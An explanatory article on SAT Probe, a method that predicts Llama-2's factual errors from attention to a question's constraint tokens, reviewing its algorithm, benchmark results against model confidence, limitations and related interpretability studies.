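# SAT Probe: predicting a language model's factual errors from its attention to the question

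## What is SAT Probe, and how does it turn attention into a prediction?

SAT Probe is a method for predicting whether a large language model will answer a factual question wrongly. It measures how strongly the model attends to the words in the question that restrict the answer, such as a person's name. A simple classifier then turns those measurements into a probability that the answer is right. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced the method in *Attention Satisfies* (2023) and tested it on Llama-2, Meta's family of openly available models. The conference version appeared at ICLR 2024.

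A language model states a wrong birth year as fluently as a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers use the term hallucination for fluent output that is factually wrong or that the text given to the model does not support. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that factual errors are harder for users to catch than answers that contradict the prompt, because they look plausible and sound confident. SAT Probe therefore ignores the wording of the answer and takes its measurements inside the model. On Llama-2, it predicted errors about as well as the model's confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own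 answer.

### Tokens, heads and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-2 splits the surname "Oubre" into "O" and "ubre". Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which the model updates in a series of layers. Llama-2 7B, the version with seven billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention operation, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

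Attention runs in parallel units called heads, 32 per layer in Llama-2 7B. For each token, a head uses the tokens' current vectors to compute a score for that token and every token before it. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then transforms the content of each scored token and multiplies it by that token's weight. The result is called the attention contribution, and the head adds it to the receiving token's vector.

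SAT Probe is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values without changing the model. Its inputs are attention weights. Researchers usually score error detectors like this by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

### How a fact reaches the answer

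SAT Probe's focus on attention is based on two earlier studies of how models recall facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". They ran the model normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which tends to make the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal vector to its value from the normal run, to find which vectors could bring back the right answer on their own.

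On average over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

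Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the copying step by cutting it. In GPT-2 and GPT-J they blocked the last token from attending to the subject's tokens over a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the damage peaked in earlier layers. They concluded that recall has three steps:

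1. MLPs in the early layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation travels to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers pull the one requested fact out of the subject's vector.

In GPT-2, the attention layers observably performed that last step for 68.2% of questions. The share fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject.

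Studies of newer models give a more complicated picture of where facts are stored. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention in the earliest layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call it simplistic to think that facts are stored in specific MLP layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found that several layers, often not adjacent, build up each fact, and that for about 80% of facts a different set of layers could do so instead.

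SAT Probe depends much more on the transport step than on where the facts are stored, and newer evidence supports the earlier account of that step. Hochman and colleagues found that processing at the entity's tokens was complete, on average, by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. When they replaced the entity's vector with a different entity's from that point upward, the right answer disappeared in more than 99% of cases. Later positions must therefore still be getting information from the entity's tokens at that stage, which they can do only through attention.

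Geva and colleagues looked only at questions that the model answered correctly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied what happens when the answer is wrong, and found that the model's attention to the name is weaker.

### Questions as sets of constraints

To study errors they needed a description of the question that says which words to watch. They borrowed one from constraint satisfaction, a branch of computer science concerned with finding solutions that meet a list of conditions. In their definition a factual query is a set of pairs

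$$\{(C_1, V_1), \dots, (C_K, V_K)\}$$

where $C_k$ is the sequence of constraint tokens, the tokens that name the constraining entity, and $V_k$ is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if an answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. An answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0.

"Who directed Titanic?" has one constraint. The constraint tokens are those of "Titanic", and the verifier checks whether the answer names the film's director. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published during 1923–1939 has two constraints. One pairs the tokens of "Ernest Hemingway" with a check on the author, and the other the tokens of "1923-1939" with a check on the date. *A Farewell to Arms* (1929) passes both checks. *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) fails only the date check and *The Great Gatsby* (1925) fails only the author check, but both count as errors.

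The relation ("directed", "was born in") is part of the verifier and adds no constraint tokens. Questions about Michael Jordan's birth year and his team would have the same $C$ and differ only in $V$.

A right/wrong label would mark both *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Great Gatsby* as wrong, although they fail different parts of the request. It also wouldn't distinguish questions the model answers easily from those it barely gets right. Viewing a question in terms of its constraints helps assess its difficulty, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured two aspects of that difficulty.

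One is the popularity of the constraining entity. They could not count how often a basketball player appears in Llama-2's training data, so they used the number of site links on the player's WikiData page as a stand-in. Gur Shelef falls in the lowest group, Kobe Bryant in the highest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked all three sizes of Llama-2 for players' birth years and obtained these accuracies:

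| Site links | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 10–20 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 20–30 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 30–40 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| over 40 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The larger models gain most on obscure players, and there is a statistical reason to expect this kind of gradient. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors after the first stage of training for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

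The other aspect is constrainedness, meaning how few answers qualify. The models were asked for a word that starts with one given letter and ends with another, because the solutions can be counted with a dictionary. From the least to the most constrained fifth of letter pairs, accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.10 for the 7B model, from 0.35 to 0.14 for 13B and from 0.42 to 0.12 for 70B. In the most constrained fifth, the 70B model did slightly worse than the 13B, although the paper describes larger models as better at every level. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to luck, because a careless guess is more likely to be right when many words qualify.

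But popularity is only a rough guide. Braslavski and colleagues compared several measures of it for rivers, natural disasters and car models, and found that they are not interchangeable. For disasters, page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias correlate at only 0.16. Popularity also affects recent models differently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three bands by their number of WikiData statements. From the least to the most popular band, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of known facts it produced) rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both measures rose for DeepSeek V3.2 and hardly changed for Llama 4 Scout. Many questions also have no popularity figure available. These are good reasons to look for a signal in the model's own processing of the particular question.

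### The algorithm

SAT Probe takes as input a prompt and a record of which tokens name each constraint. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume that this record is available. They had it in their tests because they built the prompts from templates, but a user's free-form question would need an extra step to find the constraint tokens.

1. **Run the prompt through the model.** The birth-year prompts include the opening of the reply, "The player was born in", so the last token is "in", and the next token should begin the year.
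2. **Read the attention weights.** In every layer $\ell$ and head $h$, take the weight $A^{\ell,h}_{c}$ that the last prompt token places on each constraint token $c$.
3. **Reduce each head to one number.** Take the largest weight over the constraint tokens, $A^{\ell,h}_{C} = \max_{c \in C} A^{\ell,h}_{c}$.
4. **Standardise.** For each head, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, both computed on the training questions, so that heads with habitually large weights do not swamp the others.
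5. **Fit a logistic regression.** The training labels are the verifier's outputs, 1 or 0. The fitted probe then estimates

$$P(V = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot A_C + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $A_C$ is the list of standardised maxima, $w$ holds one learned weight per head and $b$ is a constant.

Step 3 takes the maximum attention across the tokens of a name, although the recall studies identify the last token as the one that matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this is generally true but has exceptions. For the player Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama-2 7B places very little attention on "Jr" and the most on "Oubre". A probe that used only the last token would record weak attention to a name that the model was attending to. Taking the maximum avoids having to decide in advance which part of a name matters most. However, the probe then cannot distinguish attention to one token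 of the name from attention to all of them.

The number of features is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |

That is a lot of features for some of the datasets, the smallest of which has 756 prompts, with only some used for training. A regression with more features than examples can fit its training data perfectly and learn nothing useful, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the learned weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, leaving a probe that depends on a subset of the heads. The regression can give a head a negative weight if strong attention in that head tends to accompany errors.

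The paper tests three sets of inputs. SAT Probe(A), the main version, uses the attention weights as described above. SAT Probe(a) replaces each weight with the norm (the length) of the attention contribution and again takes the maximum over the constraint tokens. The two measures can differ because a head may place a large weight on a token whose transformed content is close to zero, which makes the contribution small. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) probes a closely related quantity, each head's contribution from the last token of the first entity in a sentence. The third version, Combined, adds the model's confidence to the attention features.

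All the attention features are available before the model generates any answer token, because they come from the pass through the layers that produces the first one. Confidence requires the answer, so Combined loses this advantage. The probe can predict whether an answer will be right before it exists because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so the prompt fully determines the answer. Under random sampling, the same attention features could come before a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, and the probe could at best estimate how often each occurs.

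### A worked example

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a model has only two attention heads. On the training questions, the largest attention weight on the name averages 0.20 in head 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.10 in head 2, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The fitted probe has weights of 1.2 for head 1 and 0.4 for head 2, and a bias of −0.5.

In a question about a famous player, head 1 gives the tokens of his name attention weights of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.02. The maximum, 0.30, is one standard deviation above average. Head 2's maximum is 0.14, also one standard deviation above average. For an obscure player, the maxima are 0.08 in head 1 and 0.07 in head 2.

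| | Head 1, raw | Head 1, standardised | Head 2, raw | Head 2, standardised | Score before σ | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous player | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 1.10 | about 0.75 |
| Obscure player | 0.08 | −1.2 | 0.07 | −0.75 | −2.24 | about 0.10 |

The score for the famous player is 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.10, and the score for the obscure one is 1.2 × (−1.2) + 0.4 × (−0.75) − 0.5 = −2.24. A question with average attention in both heads would score −0.5, a probability of about 0.38. If the model gets the famous player right and the obscure one wrong, the probe has ordered this pair correctly. AUROC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the probe orders correctly.

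### More than one constraint

For the Hemingway request, the probe makes two estimates, one from the attention to "Ernest Hemingway" and one from the attention to "1923-1939". Unlike a single confidence value, these show the user which constraint is at risk. The probe assumes that each constraint's influence shows up in direct attention from the prompt's last token, but *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It found that in four open-weight models, a year in the prompt affects the answer by two parallel routes. The prompt's last token can attend to the year directly, or the year can first alter the vector at the subject's last token, from which attention heads then read. A date can therefore affect the answer even when it receives little direct attention.

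SAT Probe estimates the chance that the whole answer is correct by multiplying the probabilities that each constraint is satisfied. If the probability is 0.8 for the author constraint and 0.5 for the date constraint, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This is right only if the two outcomes are independent given the attention features. Without that assumption, the probability that both constraints are satisfied could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

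In the books dataset, the author and date constraints are clearly dependent. To verify an answer, Yuksekgonul and colleagues first search WikiData for the title, and if no such book exists, both verifiers return 0. An invented title therefore fails both constraints. Suppose a model invents a title 30% of the time and otherwise always satisfies both constraints. The probability that it satisfies both is 0.7, the same as for each alone, but multiplying the two gives 0.49. Conversely, the product is too high if the model tends to satisfy one constraint at the expense of the other. For example, when asked for a Hemingway novel from the 1920s, it might name a later Hemingway novel or another author's novel from the 1920s. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks answers, so it can remain good even when every product is too low, as long as the ranking is preserved. But someone who withholds all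 answers below a probability of 0.5 would withhold answers like those in the first example, which have a 0.7 chance of being correct.

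## How well did it predict errors in Llama-2?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the probe on ten datasets with 44,233 prompts in total. Seven of the datasets have one constraint per question and three have two.

| Question | Prompts | Constraints | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 13,631 | 1 | exact match |
| Director of a film | 12,197 | 1 | exact match |
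| Founding year of a football team | 8,825 | 1 | exact match |
| Performer of a song | 2,813 | 1 | exact match |
| Citizenship of a person | 958 | 1 | exact match |
| Mother tongue of a person | 919 | 1 | exact match |
| Headquarters of an organisation | 756 | 1 | exact match |
| Book by a given author from a given period | 1,492 | 2 | WikiData lookup |
| Word with a given first and last letter | 1,352 | 2 | letter match |
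| Nobel laureate born in a given city | 1,290 | 2 | WikiData lookup |

The first four datasets come from WikiData. The questions about citizenship, mother tongue and headquarters come from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that Meng and colleagues released with their study of recall. Every question with two constraints appears twice, with the order of the constraints swapped.

### How the test worked

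Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They ran the 70B model at reduced numerical precision so that it would fit on one graphics card. For each dataset and model, they split the prompts at random into a training set and a test set, fitted a probe on the training set and scored it on the test set. They did this ten times and reported the average. They kept both orderings of a two-constraint question in the same set, so the probe never trained on a reversed copy of a test question.

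Exact match accepts an answer only if it begins with the same tokens as the reference answer. This works well for years, but it would reject a film director's correct name if the answer added a middle name. For books and laureates, a program looks up the model's answer in WikiData, retrieves the relevant fields, such as the list of authors, and uses GPT-3.5 to check whether the constraint appears there. For the word questions, the program only compares letters and doesn't check that the word exists, so "uxd" would pass as a word that starts with u and ends with d.

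The main baseline is the model's confidence in its answer. The second is popularity, measured by the number of site links, which is available only for the four single-constraint WikiData datasets. The third always predicts the more common outcome, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Besides AUROC, the paper reports two error rates, both based on ranking all answers by a detector's score. The top-20% risk is the share of wrong answers in the highest-scoring fifth, which should be low. The bottom-20% risk is the same share in the lowest-scoring fifth, which should be high. Both depend on how often the model is right. Llama-2 7B gets only 13% of the football founding years right, so even a perfect detector's top fifth would be 35% wrong. The top fifth was 63% wrong when ranked by SAT Probe and 60% wrong when ranked by confidence.

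### Attention against confidence

These are some of the AUROC scores, chosen to show where each method scores highest. "SAT Probe" is the main version, which uses attention weights. "Combined" uses both attention weights and confidence.

| Question | Llama-2 | Confidence | SAT Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball birth years | 7B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Basketball birth years | 70B | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
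| Film directors | 7B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Headquarters | 7B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Citizenship | 7B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Citizenship | 70B | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Mother tongue | 70B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nobel laureates (two constraints) | 13B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Words (two constraints) | 70B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe SAT Probe as comparable to confidence, and on average it is: across the 21 single-constraint results (seven datasets, three models), the mean AUROC is 0.81 for SAT Probe and 0.80 for confidence. But that average weights every dataset equally, so the 919 mother-tongue prompts count as much as the 13,631 about basketball players. Confidence scores higher in 14 of the 21 cases, SAT Probe in six, and they tie in one. SAT Probe scores higher only on citizenship and mother tongue. On the four WikiData datasets, which hold 93%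 of the single-constraint prompts, confidence scores higher at every model size.

SAT Probe does better against confidence on questions with two constraints, beating it in six of nine cases. Both methods score lower on these questions, though, and SAT Probe's scores range from 0.63 to 0.84.

Model size also matters a lot in the basketball results, where the gap between the two methods is 0.01 for 7B and 13B but 0.10 for 70B. The 70B model gets 34% of the birth years wrong. Among the fifth of its answers ranked safest by confidence, 1% are wrong, compared with 6% when ranked by SAT Probe and 7% when ranked by popularity. SAT Probe was therefore only slightly better than counting site links at picking out the largest model's safest answers, though it has a higher AUROC than popularity in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.18.

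SAT Probe's best results are somewhat suspect. Llama-2's accuracy on birth years rises from 18% for the 7B model to 66% for the 70B, but on mother tongues it is 48% for 7B and 46% for both larger models, and on citizenship it only rises from 63% to 69%. Many of the "errors" on mother tongues and citizenship probably come from the form of the answer, since it would be odd if a model ten times larger knew no more about people's native languages. The prompt "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from" is awkward, and a model could continue it correctly in words that exact match rejects. That might also explain why confidence does no better than guessing on citizenship at 7B. If certain kinds of name tend to lead to a rejected wording, a probe could score well by recognising the kind of name, without detecting gaps in the model's knowledge.

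Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't test a classifier trained only on the question's text, so we can't tell how much of the 0.98 for mother tongue comes from the names themselves. *PARALLAX* (2026) makes this comparison for every detector score above 0.85 on Llama-3.3-70B. On two datasets, HaluEval and MedHallu, a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the text beat the detector that had reached such a score. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether six open models would answer trivia questions correctly. A text-only classifier did slightly better than a probe of the models' internal vectors on the dataset that both had trained on, and fell behind only on new datasets.

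Adding confidence to the attention features usually helps. Combined scores higher than either method alone in 16 of the 30 cases, ties the better one in ten and scores below it in four. The gain is large for headquarters at 7B, where the separate methods score 0.77 and 0.75 and Combined scores 0.84. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain the gains by the two methods making different mistakes. In some cases the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence but places almost no attention on the name. The two methods disagree more in larger models.

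The clearest exception is citizenship at 70B, where attention alone scores 0.78 and Combined scores 0.70. The paper doesn't explain this drop. Adding one weak input shouldn't lower the score of a well-determined fit that much, which suggests that this regression, with thousands of inputs and a few hundred training prompts, is not well determined.

The paper also states that attention weights work better than SAT Probe(a), the version that uses the size of the attention contributions. Its tables support this only for two-constraint questions, where weights do better in seven of nine comparisons. On single-constraint questions, the contributions do better in eight comparisons, worse in two and equally well in eleven, and the differences are mostly small.

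### Judging each constraint separately

To check the estimates for single constraints, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a separate probe for each constraint in the two-constraint datasets and scored it against that constraint's verifier. Each cell in this table gives the AUROC, followed by the share of answers that satisfy the constraint.

| Constraint | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book: author | 0.84 (38%) | 0.87 (25%) | 0.85 (32%) |
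| Book: period | 0.71 (11%) | 0.70 (8%) | 0.82 (16%) |
| Person: won a Nobel Prize | 0.72 (62%) | 0.77 (64%) | 0.60 (74%) |
| Person: born in the city | 0.68 (6%) | 0.66 (8%) | 0.72 (16%) |
| Word: starts with the letter | 0.85 (93%) | 0.93 (89%) | 0.88 (85%) |
| Word: ends with the letter | 0.62 (23%) | 0.61 (27%) | 0.75 (32%) |

On the word questions, Llama-2 7B nearly always gets the first letter right and usually gets the last one wrong. The probe predicts the rare first-letter failures well (0.85) but the common last-letter failures poorly (0.62), so it is weakest on the constraint that causes most of the wrong answers. The same is true of the Nobel questions at 7B, though by a smaller margin.

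These results average 0.75, compared with 0.81 for single-constraint questions, and the paper calls the two comparable. The only baseline is the constant guess, because confidence gives no separate estimate for each constraint. But one could still rank the answers by confidence and score that ranking against each verifier. Confidence might have done about as well as the probe for the last letter, which mostly decides whether the whole answer is right.

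The accuracy figures for these datasets are also inconsistent. A model's answers can't satisfy both constraints more often than they satisfy one of them, yet the paper reports that Llama-2 7B gets 12% of the Nobel questions right overall, while only 6% of its answers meet the city constraint. The overall figure is similarly too high for all three datasets and all three models, by one to six percentage points. This may only mean that the figures come from different subsets of the prompts. It doesn't show that the AUROC scores are wrong, but the overall accuracies can't be accepted as reported.

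### Stopping halfway through the layers

SAT Probe can predict errors before the model reaches its last layer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues refitted the probe on the single-constraint datasets, using only the attention weights up to different intermediate layers. For the 7B and 13B models, the first half of the layers gave about the same AUROC as all of them on most datasets. A system could therefore stop as soon as the probe predicts a failure, cutting computing time on those questions by about 50%. For the 70B model, the later layers added more information, so stopping early made the predictions slightly less accurate.

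The result for the smaller models is slightly surprising, because the recall studies found that attention fetches the requested fact in the middle and upper layers. A probe that stops halfway misses much of that step, so whatever it detects must be present earlier. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B. They used the internal vector at the last token of the question instead of attention weights, and their predictions of whether the model would answer correctly stopped improving much after the middle layers.

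Early stopping is more useful when it raises fewer false alarms. When the probe used all layers, 95% of the lowest-scoring fifth of the 7B model's birth-year answers were wrong, so withholding them would lose few correct answers. For the 70B model, 73% were wrong, so more than a quarter of the withheld answers would have been right. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that a system could pass such questions to a larger model instead of refusing to answer them.

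Early prediction may also be harder for models that reason at length before they answer, which Llama-2 did not do in these tests. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used the internal vectors of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, taken before it began to write, to try to predict whether it would succeed. At the high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on one task, and a non-linear probe reached 0.76. The study did not test attention weights, but they too are taken before the model has done any reasoning.

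### One probe for all relations

A separate probe for every kind of question would be impractical, since each needs its own labelled answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a single probe on half of the prompts from all seven single-constraint datasets together and tested it on the other half of each. These are the AUROC scores of the separate probes, followed by those of the shared one:

| Question | 7B | 13B | 70B |
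|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball birth years | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Film directors | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.67 |
| Football founding years | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
| Song performers | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.69 |
| Citizenship | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Headquarters | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.74 → 0.66 |

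The average loss is 0.01 for the 7B model, 0.03 for 13B and 0.06 for 70B. The paper calls these changes minor fluctuations. That is fair for 7B, but the losses are larger for the other two models, and the changes are almost always losses. The paper also says that the shared probe remains better than popularity, but on football teams at 70B the probe scores 0.71, below the 0.76 that popularity achieves without training.

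More importantly, the shared probe was trained on examples of every relation it was tested on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues see potential for a general-purpose detector of factual errors, but such a detector would have to work on relations absent from its training data. They could have tested this by training on six of the datasets and testing on the seventh.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, ran this kind of test with probes of internal vectors on seven question-answering datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. When they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially in every case. Yet training on all seven at once worked almost as well as training a separate probe for each. SAT Probe's similar result at 7B is therefore little evidence of how it would perform on new tasks. With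 the same L1 penalty that SAT Probe uses, probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely different inputs.

More hopefully, Azizian and colleagues found that probes did transfer among three datasets of general factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on trivia alone, and it beat the best baseline by 10 to 22 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on the birth years of notable people, but failed on mathematical word problems. An attention probe trained on basketball players and films might therefore also work on questions such as who painted a picture, but this is a guess, because neither study used attention weights.

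### Labels, templates and small datasets

Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that exact match is strict and "could introduce noise". *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored several detectors twice on the same answers, once with labels based on word overlap with the reference answer and once with labels from GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with human judges. With the GPT-4o mini labels, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure closely related to confidence, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, but rose from 0.73 to 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. So bad labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is, and it is hard to know in advance which will happen. Exact match should be far less noisy for a year than for a citizenship or a song's performer. The basketball and football scores are therefore the most trustworthy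 in the paper, and confidence does better on both.

The small datasets are another weakness. The L1 penalty makes it possible to fit 5,120 inputs to a few hundred prompts, but it does not make the fit reliable. Most of the standard errors in the tables are 0.01 or less, but they only measure how much the score varies when the same prompts are divided differently, not how the score would change with new prompts. In the word dataset, even the test questions aren't very new, since there are only 26 letters and each comes up many times in training.

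All the prompts in a dataset also follow one template, so the basketball questions, for example, differ only in the name. The last token's attention to a name may well depend on how far back the name is and on the words between them, so a probe fitted to one template could fail on a paraphrase. The paper did not test this. The templates also supplied the constraint tokens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave finding these tokens in arbitrary questions to future work, though several later detectors do not need them.

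The choice of questions limits the results as well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided very obscure facts, on which the models would almost always fail, and picked relations that were suited to automatic checking. They studied only questions whose constraints must all hold at once, and say that their framework does not cover every factual question. Weak attention also does not account for every error, since the model sometimes attended to the name and still got the answer wrong. The authors write that what the attention patterns contain "remains opaque".

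## Why would attention to a name go with a correct answer?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the probe after noticing a pattern in the birth-year questions about basketball players. They drew heat maps of the attention contribution from each player's name to the last token, with one row per question and one column per layer. The contributions were strong in the 25 questions that Llama-2 answered most confidently and weak in the 25 it answered least confidently. These extremes show a cleaner contrast than a random sample would, so their other analysis of the same questions is more informative. They summed each name's contribution over all layers, grouped the questions by that total and found that accuracy rose with the total.

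The authors note that more attention could instead have gone with more errors. This happens in a different task. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) gave ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is a false claim. In all ten, the last token attended more to the claim, on average, when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. So strong attention to a question's key words does not indicate a correct answer in every task.

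Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared pairs of Llama-2 models on the same players. Both models usually got the year right when both attended strongly to the name, and usually got it wrong when both attended weakly. When only the larger model attended strongly, usually only the larger model was right. The researchers conclude that larger models attend more and are right more often. But they divide the attention totals by their maximum, so they are comparing relative attention. Each cell of their plot also shows only the most common outcome.

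Attention also carries information about how famous the player is. SAT Probe tests this on the 4,022 players with at least 15 site links, using a regression fitted on half of them to predict the popularity of the other half from attention weights alone. In all three models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. The test left out about 70% of the players, including all the most obscure ones, because the authors found less meaningful signal among them.

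These results have two possible explanations. Attention to the name may help produce the right answer by carrying the fact from the name to the end of the prompt. Or attention and accuracy may both follow from the model's familiarity with the name, in which case making the model attend more would change little. Both could be partly true. Experiments that block attention to the name show that the model needs some of it, and *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found the same in English and other languages, with the largest losses when it blocked attention in layers 10 to 20. But these experiments don't show that more attention would correct a wrong answer.

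### How recognising a name changes attention

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found evidence that familiarity controls attention. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where the $d_j$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant vector, and $a_j$ measures how strongly direction $j$ is present. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given vector. Researchers work out what a direction represents by looking at which texts make it active.

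The study used existing autoencoders for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and for Llama 3.1 8B. Its dataset had 34,734 players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and the authors dropped the rest. They then looked at the last token of each name and scored every direction by

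$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of entities in each group on which the direction is active. A matching score, with the signs reversed, picks out directions for known entities. To find general directions, they chose the ones with the best score on their worst entity type.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" direction is active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the best "unknown" direction is active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 2B was active 53% of the time and the "known" direction 6%. On ordinary web text, the directions' correlation with the probability of the token was below 0.07 in every model, which suggests that they don't only track how predictable the words of a name are.

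To test whether these directions affect attention, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one of them to the vector at the last token of a name. This is called steering. A later head sets its attention to the name by comparing a "query" computed from the last token of the prompt with a "key" computed from the name's vector. Steering changes the key, so it can change the attention.

In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads extract facts from names. Given the name Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads normally attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction lowered their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" direction raised it for unknown names.

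A large enough change to the vector might disturb attention whatever its direction, so the authors compared the effect with the effects of random vectors and random directions from the autoencoder. For each model, they ran ten statistical tests, each against a different random direction, using 100 prompts and averaging over the later heads. The table shows how many tests found a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

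| Model | "Known" direction raises attention | "Unknown" direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the "unknown" direction in the 9B model, which hardly differed from a random one. The second-best "unknown" direction in that model passed nine of the ten tests. This makes the failure less worrying, but success with a direction picked after the first one failed is weaker evidence than success with the first pick.

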